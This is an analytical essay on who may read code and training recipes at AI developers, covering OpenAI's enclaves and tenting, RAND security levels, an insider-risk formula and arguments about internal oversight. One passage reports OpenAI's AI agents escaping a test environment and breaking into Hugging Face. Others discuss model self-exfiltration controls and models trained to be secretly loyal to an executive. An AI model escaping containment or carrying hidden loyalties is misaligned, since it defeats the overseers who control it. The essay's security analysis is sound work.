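If each of the 80 researchers exports one fix every two weeks, the reviewers have 40 to check each week. At 15 minutes each, that is ten hours of work, which is manageable for a company this size. The bigger problem may be that researchers are tempted to skip the export. Lena's run works after the first step, and she gains little from the other four. The enclave could fill up with improved copies of shared libraries while Omar's users keep hitting bugs that Lena fixed months ago.

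She could instead describe the bug to Omar and let him write the fix. No file crosses the boundary, and this is quicker for a rounding error. It relies on her judgment about what to mention, because the rules control what her account can access but not what she remembers.

Some fixes can't go into the shared version of a library. If Lena changes the library to support a new kind of calculation, the change itself is the secret, so the company has to maintain two versions or wait until a rival publishes the idea.

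### OpenAI's research environments and its monorepo

Most of what outsiders know about access at AI developers concerns OpenAI. In a 2024 post on its research supercomputers, the company described a series of enclave-like research environments for developing frontier models. Their networks blocked outgoing traffic by default and allowed it only to listed destinations. Private connections to the storage that held weights reduced the storage's exposure to the internet. OpenAI limited who could create or start the pipelines that build its infrastructure, and it required several people to approve a change before deployment.

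These are OpenAI's own claims, although it said a security consultancy had tested the environment. The post also says that research sometimes needs exceptions, with other safeguards to make up for them. It doesn't say whether recipe code stayed inside these environments or how many people could enter them.

Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until mid-2025 and helped build its coding agent, Codex, writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info) that the company kept much of its code in a "giant monorepo", mostly in Python. He doesn't discuss who could read which parts of it, but he mentions several Slack chat workspaces with different permissions. He also describes OpenAI as "a very secretive place" where he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on.

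His account also suggests that a shared repository may not prevent duplicated work. He saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues, and three or four prototypes of Codex before the company chose to launch one. Teams started building without asking for permission. One would expect duplicated work from Apple's secrecy, but it can evidently happen without such secrecy.

He also says that when the Codex team needed experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet its launch date, it asked their managers and got two the next day. At a company strictly divided into tiers, those engineers could have spent their first days waiting for access.

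### Information tenting

In July 2025, the same month as French-Owen's essay, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, citing several unnamed people close to the company. The accounts below all summarize that report, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

OpenAI's central practice was "information tenting". Staff could discuss a project or see its code and data only if the company had admitted them to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). For example, staff working on the reasoning model o1, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had been granted access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection, and required fingerprint scans for some rooms.

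One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", as one would expect from a tent with a single boundary. Someone who needed one result from the o1 project could be admitted to all of it or kept out, and no rule inside the tent separated the recipe from the test scores. Apple's car project seems to have had a similar weakness. The newspaper's source also said that OpenAI had since begun to give more people access to the things they needed without giving them access to others, which is closer to need-to-know.

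The secrecy frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration between them, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. None of the accounts gives a figure for the delay.

The reason for the change is also uncertain. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI said it wasn't responding to any particular incident. Tents would have been an odd response to DeepSeek, because OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which tents can't prevent.

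French-Owen's account of a large shared repository and the Financial Times' account of closed tents are consistent if OpenAI put tents around selected projects and left the rest open. Later reporting supports this. In November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a monorepo, and that anybody with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (reprinted by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*).

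OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. Both accounts could be true, since "much" allows for exceptions and people can disagree about which details are critical. As OpenAI describes it, the arrangement resembles tiers 1, 3 and 4 of the example, though it is unclear where the training infrastructure belongs.

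The five people also said that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. One of them and OpenAI itself said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. In 2023, before these restrictions, a hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said he had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

### The summer of 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 breached OpenAI's security boundaries, one from inside and one from outside. In the first, OpenAI's own AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In the second, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, took over an OpenAI employee's account that was connected to the monorepo and proposed one harmless change to show that they could.

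According to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, the researchers stopped without reading the source code, so nobody knows how much that account could have opened or whether it could have reached the separate repositories. OpenAI fixed the problem within about 14 hours of the report. In the same article, Erik Avakian, a security adviser, recommends against putting code that needs different levels of protection in the same monorepo. The size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

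In August OpenAI said it had stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and had then decided case by case which work could resume. It required stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model, and it removed shared services that an attacker might use to move from one system to another. It designed the new network controls so that taking over one program isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

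OpenAI applied the strictest version to work on Astra, its next model, which it thought might be dangerously good at hacking. In mid-August, a significant share of that work was still paused until engineers moved it to the new environments. The company said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its expanded monitoring of models uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

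Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, told reporters that the measures were "by no means sufficient", according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November 18 OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, because isolated environments alone had failed to contain the most capable models.

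These changes limit what AI systems can reach, and they also make theft by people somewhat harder, since a network boundary blocks uploads by spies as well as by AI agents. Apart from a reference to fewer standing privileges, the August post has no information on whether an engineer who works on ChatGPT can still open another team's code.

In August Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive in charge of product development, also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Three people told Reuters that staff had often modified the test environments for their own work and that those changes were not always checked for security problems. An enclave's boundary is also software, so people who find it inconvenient shouldn't be able to edit it without an outside review. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

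On November 2, the day before the Reuters report, OpenAI announced another round of security work, this time with outside researchers. The researchers came from Cathedral Systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). In late October, the startup had said it broke into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the data included some business contact information and basic user account records. It is unclear from this reply whether the channels contained anything about training methods.

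### RAND's levels and the other developers

Developers often describe their security by the kind of attacker it should stop. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, which defines five security levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
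| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The security levels were written for weights. The recommendations at SL3, the first level to address insiders, include keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and letting people use the weights only through a narrow interface. The interface works because a researcher can run a model without seeing its weights. Lena can't write a recipe without reading it, so to protect recipes equally well, a company has to rely more on choosing who gets access and controlling what leaves.

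Anthropic's measures show the same difference. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard called ASL-3. It claimed to have more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems holding them. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes per second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours, giving the company time to notice, while stealing a megabyte of recipes would take a tenth of a second.

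The standard was meant to stop attackers other than states. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic changed its policy so that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had or could request access to the systems that process weights. By Anthropic's own description, the standard therefore fell short of the insider protection that RAND places at SL3. The best public evidence about access to methods, rather than weights, is a 2023 interview in which chief executive Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that few people at Anthropic knew all of its most valuable methods. The company was much smaller then.

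Google uses RAND's scale directly. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protecting weights in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google doesn't seem to have published who may read the code behind its Gemini models, although its main repository has long allowed it to restrict access to individual files.

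Meta and xAI have said less. In its framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk and to limit access to a small number of experts. That limit applies only after a model is found to be dangerous, by which time many engineers may have read the code that produced it. In August 2025 xAI claimed that its security could stop determined non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models. It didn't explain how, and that month it accused a former engineer of copying confidential files about them.

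### The EU code and insiders

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about insiders. It is voluntary, and its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter state which attackers their security should stop, and the list has to include insiders. The code recommends several measures, or others that work equally well:

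- background checks on staff and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that control such access
- training in how to recognize and report insider threats
- a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights
- encryption of the weights wherever the company stores or sends them
- a review, at least every six months, of which people and programs may reach them
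- isolation of models, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

The measures protect weights, so a company could carry them all out and still let every engineer read its training recipes. But it would have to restrict some code, because the programs that store, encrypt and release the weights are part of the systems that control access. In the four-tier example, some of these programs belong to the training infrastructure, which 300 people can read and many can change. A company that carries out the measures would need to move these programs up a tier or require the owners of the weights to approve every change.

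NIST's 2024 guidance on developing AI models securely covers a little more than the EU code because it recommends protecting configuration parameters as well as weights from unauthorized access. Those parameters could include the settings in a training recipe. The guidance also advises developers to consider stronger measures in proportion to the risk, such as approval by several people and environments with no network connection. Each company has to decide which of its settings justify these measures.

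## Weighing lost productivity against insider risk

A developer that sorts its code into tiers must decide for each directory whether an engineer's access is worth the risk. A short formula shows what the decision depends on, though most of its inputs are unknown.

### A break-even formula

Nina works on the chat app at the invented AI developer with 1,000 engineers. She can read a directory that she doesn't strictly need. Four quantities decide whether the company should close it to her:

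- q is the chance that she, or someone using her account, leaks the directory in a given year.
- V is the company's loss if that happens.
- w is the yearly value of her work.
- d is the share of that value the company loses if she can't read the directory.

Closing the directory saves the company about q × V a year and costs it w × d. The company should close it when:

```
q × V > w × d
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 1 in 10,000 and w is $500,000. If V is $1 billion, closing the directory saves $100,000 a year, a fifth of the value of Nina's work. The company should close it unless she would lose more than 20% of her output, or about 400 hours of a 2,000-hour working year. If V is $10 million, the saving is $1,000 and the break-even point falls to 0.2%, or four hours a year, which she could lose waiting for a single approval.

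Nina would probably lose more than four hours and far less than 400, so the company should close the first directory to her and leave the second open. The exact figures matter more for directories in between. If she would lose 1% of her output, the two sides are equal when V is $50 million.

V is the company's own loss, which may differ greatly from a thief's gain. xAI claimed that the files it accused Xuechen Li of copying could save competitors billions of dollars in research, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). Even if that were true, xAI's loss would be much smaller if its rivals would have worked out the same methods within a few months anyway.

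### How often insiders leak

Public figures for q differ by a factor of hundreds. Google fired 18 people over security incidents in 2018, 26 in 2019 and 36 in 2020, according to Vice's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*. In 2020, 86% of security allegations against employees involved mishandling confidential information, such as passing internal material to outsiders.

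CPO Magazine's *Leaked Documents Indicate Google Fired Dozens for Data Misuse* compares the firings with an estimated workforce of 100,000 and gives a rate of 0.04% a year. That rate fits only 2020, which had the most firings of the three years. The average was about 27 people a year, or 0.027%.

This estimate of q, the chance of losing one directory, is too high in that it covers every kind of confidential material, including user data in some cases. But it also leaves out everyone Google didn't catch and those it only warned or retrained, which lowers it.

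The rate for government espionage is much lower. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) used public sources to identify 67 Americans who began espionage-related offenses between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year. About 4.25 million people held US security clearances in 2015 (FAS, *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, 2016). If that number had applied throughout the period, about 1 in 1.6 million clearance holders would have begun such offenses each year.

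Some of the 67 had no clearance, so the rate of known cases among clearance holders is lower still. But nobody can count the spies who were never caught. John Walker spied on the US Navy for 20 years before his arrest.

The table shows how much output Nina would have to lose before the company should leave a directory open to her, with her work still worth $500,000 a year:

| Yearly chance of a leak | Basis | Directory worth $10 million | Directory worth $1 billion |
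|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1.6 million | Known espionage cases per clearance holder | 0.001% (90 seconds a year) | 0.13% (2.5 hours) |
| 1 in 10,000 | Invented | 0.2% (4 hours) | 20% (400 hours) |
| 2.7 in 10,000 | Google's security firings | 0.5% (11 hours) | 54% (1,080 hours) |

If the espionage rate is right, the company should leave even the billion-dollar directory open to anyone who would lose more than an afternoon a year without it, whereas Google's rate would justify closing it to almost everyone who doesn't work on it. The espionage rate is probably too low for an AI developer, which hires quickly and doesn't put its staff through government vetting, and Google's rate is probably too high for any single directory. The invented figure lies between the two, which is only a weak reason to trust it.

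### Unequal and linked chances

The formula gives Nina an average chance of leaking, but the people rivals most want to hire usually need the code anyway. The San Francisco Standard reports that Li, for example, was one of roughly 20 early engineers on xAI's Grok model. Closing a directory to people like Nina removes the readers least likely to take it to a rival, so it prevents less loss than the average rate suggests.

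The risk of account theft is spread more evenly across engineers, because honest ones can have their passwords stolen too. The organizations in Ponemon (2026), *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, averaged 6.3 incidents a year involving malicious insiders and 5.3 involving stolen employee logins. If the same ratio held at an AI developer, counting stolen accounts would raise q by about 84%.

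The study can't provide an estimate of q, because all 354 organizations had already had at least one serious insider incident, according to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year*. DTEX sponsored the study and sells products for managing insider risk. The organizations also ranged from 500 staff to more than 75,000, so an average of 6.3 incidents would mean one for every 79 employees at the smallest and one for every 12,000 at the largest. The average cost of a malicious incident, $742,125, isn't an estimate of V either, because much of it consists of labor, technology and disruption to business.

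The risks of leaks from different accounts aren't independent, because a thief who breaks into the login system gets many accounts at once. Removing one employee's access to a directory doesn't protect it from that thief if another stolen account can read it.

Thieves can also get a secret without reading any code. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed source code or model weights, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The charges are unproven, and his lawyer said the alleged conduct was out of character. If half of the people who would have leaked a directory found another way to the same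 secret, closing the directory would save only half of q × V, and the 20% in the first example would become 10%.

### The second leak

The formula gives absurd results when summed over a large company. If 30,000 engineers can read the billion-dollar directory and q is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives three expected leaks a year and an expected loss of $3 billion from a secret worth $1 billion.

The reason is that most of the damage comes from the first leak. If later leaks cost nothing, what matters is the chance of at least one:

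```
1 - (1 - 1/10,000)^30,000 = about 95%
```

Closing the directory to Nina alone then helps only if none of the other 29,999 readers leaks it, and the chance of that is 5%. The saving falls from $100,000 to about $5,000, and the break-even point falls from 20% to 1%. A manager who considered engineers one at a time might never restrict anyone's access.

If the company closes the directory to everyone except 100 people, the chance of a leak drops from 95% to 1%, which saves about $940 million in the first year. That is about $31,000 for each engineer who loses access, so closing is worthwhile if these engineers lose less than about 6% of their output on average. An open company should therefore decide on access for whole groups of readers. At a developer with 1,000 engineers, the correction matters much less because it reduces the saving for the last reader by only about a tenth.

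Later leaks still do some harm. A second thief may sell to a different rival, or confirm what the first one supplied, as Theodore Hall did for the Soviet Union. Confirmation matters less for code, because the buyer can run it to see whether it works.

### How much access adds to the work

Judging by Google's logs of who reads other teams' code, d varies widely. It is probably highest for people who maintain shared libraries. Suppose Omar, who maintains the training library, would lose 10% of his output if he could not see how the recipes call his functions. At the invented value of q, the company should close the recipes to him only if they are worth more than $500 million. For Nina, who would lose 1%, the threshold is $50 million. The company could reasonably give them different access to the same directory, even though neither strictly needs it.

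Closing several directories may reduce productivity by more than the sum of the losses from closing each one alone. Suppose two directories both contain a good example of how to load training data. If the company closes either one, an engineer can use the other and loses nothing. If it closes both, she has to work out the method herself. A team that tests each closure separately could approve both without anticipating this loss.

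### Speed in a race

The formula assumes the same loss every year, but a company that uses its own AI models for research may fall further behind over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its productivity would normally double every year and that restricting access to code slows this growth by 5%. Its productivity would be 3% lower than it would otherwise have been after one year, 7% lower after two years, and 10% lower after three.

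Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the industry's weak security on tense competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and states.

A race also raises V, which qualifies DePue's point. A rival that steals a good research method also gains speed, and its lead grows in the same way. Whether a race favors open or closed code depends on which effect is larger, and that probably varies by directory. A leaked data mixture helps a rival once, but a leaked method for automating experiments could help it with everything it does afterwards.

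The company also leaves out losses that fall on others, who may suffer much of the harm if a hostile government gets a training recipe. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore restrict access to less code than its government would like. It will also count every lost hour against the restrictions, although someone who thinks AI development is moving too fast might not mind some of the delay.

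### Colleagues who can't see the work can't question it

So far the formula treats Nina as a possible leak and as a worker. She might also notice something wrong.

This matters most before a model's release. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, the most advanced future AI systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. At that stage few people outside the company can examine the system, so the company's own staff have to find its faults.

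Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most detailed argument that secrecy would spoil this check, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. His argument has four steps:

1. Company leaders will want to keep AGI secret for months, because they fear a public backlash, government restrictions and faster rivals.
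2. Only a few teams inside a closed group will know what the newest systems can do, together with the leadership and the security staff.
3. A few dozen people will therefore have to judge whether the systems are trustworthy, and an equally small group will decide which of their worries to act on.
4. That group will probably conclude that a system is safe when it isn't.

He compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and did calculations before deciding it was safe. He expects the arguments about AGI to involve more speculation and fewer calculations.

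Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because it would start a race that the least careful developer would win. He now thinks the race is happening anyway. He admits that openness would let bad actors learn some things sooner, but argues that people exaggerate this harm because the main foreign rivals will find out through spying. He points out that Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

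The last two steps are the weakest. Having many independent readers helps only if they understand the code and someone acts on their objections. Most engineers at a large company don't work on AI safety. Kokotajlo presents his prediction as his own view and says he isn't confident in it.

His remedies also concern source code less than one might expect. He wants companies to publish what their best internal systems can do, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those systems, and let employees publicly criticize the company's safety case (its documented argument that a system is safe). He doesn't want terrorists to have the weights. A company could do all of this and still keep most engineers from seeing its training recipes.

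### When the secret is also the safety problem

Some warnings do depend on access to the code. In September 2026 OpenAI's security team questioned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The company fired them a week later. All three had raised concerns internally about possible new architectures that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni had also co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

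OpenAI said the researchers had violated policies on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. The published accounts don't settle the dispute. But both sides agree that the subject was sensitive, and the researchers' safety concerns were about that same subject. Restricting access to a model's architecture also prevents engineers who can't see it from objecting to it.

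Outside overseers face the same limit. Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but told its employees not to share model architectures with them because the information might leak. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

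A company can reduce the conflict by giving safety reviewers need-to-know access. If the invented developer added five reviewers to the 80 people who can read its recipes, the chance of a leak would rise by about 6%. With q at 1 in 10,000 and recipes worth $1 billion, the added expected loss would be about $500,000 a year, a modest price for further review of a frontier model. Reviewers can't fully replace curious colleagues, though, because they look at what the company asks them to look at and may depend on the people whose work they review.

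The formula can include this. Let s be the chance that Nina notices and reports a serious problem in the directory in a given year, and H the harm that her report prevents. The company should then close the directory when:

```
q × V > w × d + s × H
```

With invented values of 1 in 100,000 for s and $10 billion for H, s × H is $100,000, which cancels the whole saving from closing the billion-dollar directory. A second report adds less than the first, as a second leak does. Nobody seems to have estimated s, and much of H would fall on people outside the company, so its managers have a reason to set s × H at zero.

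### Fewer witnesses and more power

The harm might also be deliberate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a few people could use very advanced AI to take over a country. One risk factor it describes is exclusive access: as AI systems become more dangerous, companies will restrict who may use them, but the chief executive may be exempt and could demand unmonitored access in the name of productivity. Once AI systems can do the research, executives may no longer need the human researchers who could refuse to help or report what they were doing.

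An executive could also have the next generation of models trained to be secretly loyal to him. Someone who reads the training code or data might discover this, and Davidson and colleagues recommend audits of both. If only the executive and his AI systems can read the code, the secret loyalty may go undetected.

The 2025 paper "AI-Enabled Coups" assumes AI far more capable than the systems of its time, and it makes no claim about how many executives would want to seize power. Its concern about executives doesn't mean code should be open to everybody. The paper also recommends strong information security that is robust against senior executives, partly to stop anyone from inserting secret loyalties. A company that closes its training code should make its chief executive follow the same rules as everyone else and log the executive's access. It should also keep enough independent readers of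 the code that no manager can remove all of them at once.

Cutting access from 1,000 readers to 80 probably loses few possible witnesses who understand the recipes, but cutting it from 80 to three would lose most of them. This is a reason to worry about very small groups in particular.

### Morale, suspicion and coercion

Restricting access to code can also make a company a worse place to work. City AM reports that OpenAI's information tents kept even senior staff out of each other's projects. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that some employees found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. Neither account shows whether anybody resigned or turned down a job because of them.

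Even a few extra resignations could offset much of the benefit of restricting less valuable code. If the hypothetical developer closed a $10 million directory to 1,000 engineers, it would save about $1 million a year. If the restriction made two more people leave each year, and replacing each one took half a year's work, the company would lose half of that saving. For a billion-dollar directory, the same two resignations would offset very little of the saving.

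Restricting access to code also has advantages for staff. If a recipe leaks and 1,000 people could have read it, all of them are suspects, and the company may want to search their messages and phones. If only 80 could have read it, the other 920 are mostly free of suspicion. Some US officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at technology companies a security weakness, so suspicion may fall more heavily on foreign-born staff. An access list based on people's work gives a foreign-born engineer some evidence in her favor. But if the company uses nationality to decide who gets access, it treats her as a suspect from the start.

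AI developers also expect spies to approach their employees. In training, OpenAI has warned staff that outsiders might offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. In one scenario, a stranger befriended an employee at a playground and asked about their work. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings. Randy Watt, a security consultant, told the newspaper that spies may also look for personal secrets they can use for blackmail.

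Closing code would plausibly protect employees, though none of the people quoted there argues this. A spy who knows that Nina can't open a recipe would have little reason to blackmail her for it. The pressure would fall on the 80 people who can open it, and the company would owe them more protection, such as a way to report an approach without damaging their careers.

This benefit is also limited, because the training describes approaches by foreign intelligence services, which recruited fewer than a quarter of the Americans who began spying after 1990. Herbig found that 60% of these spies had volunteered and that family or friends had recruited 40% of the rest.
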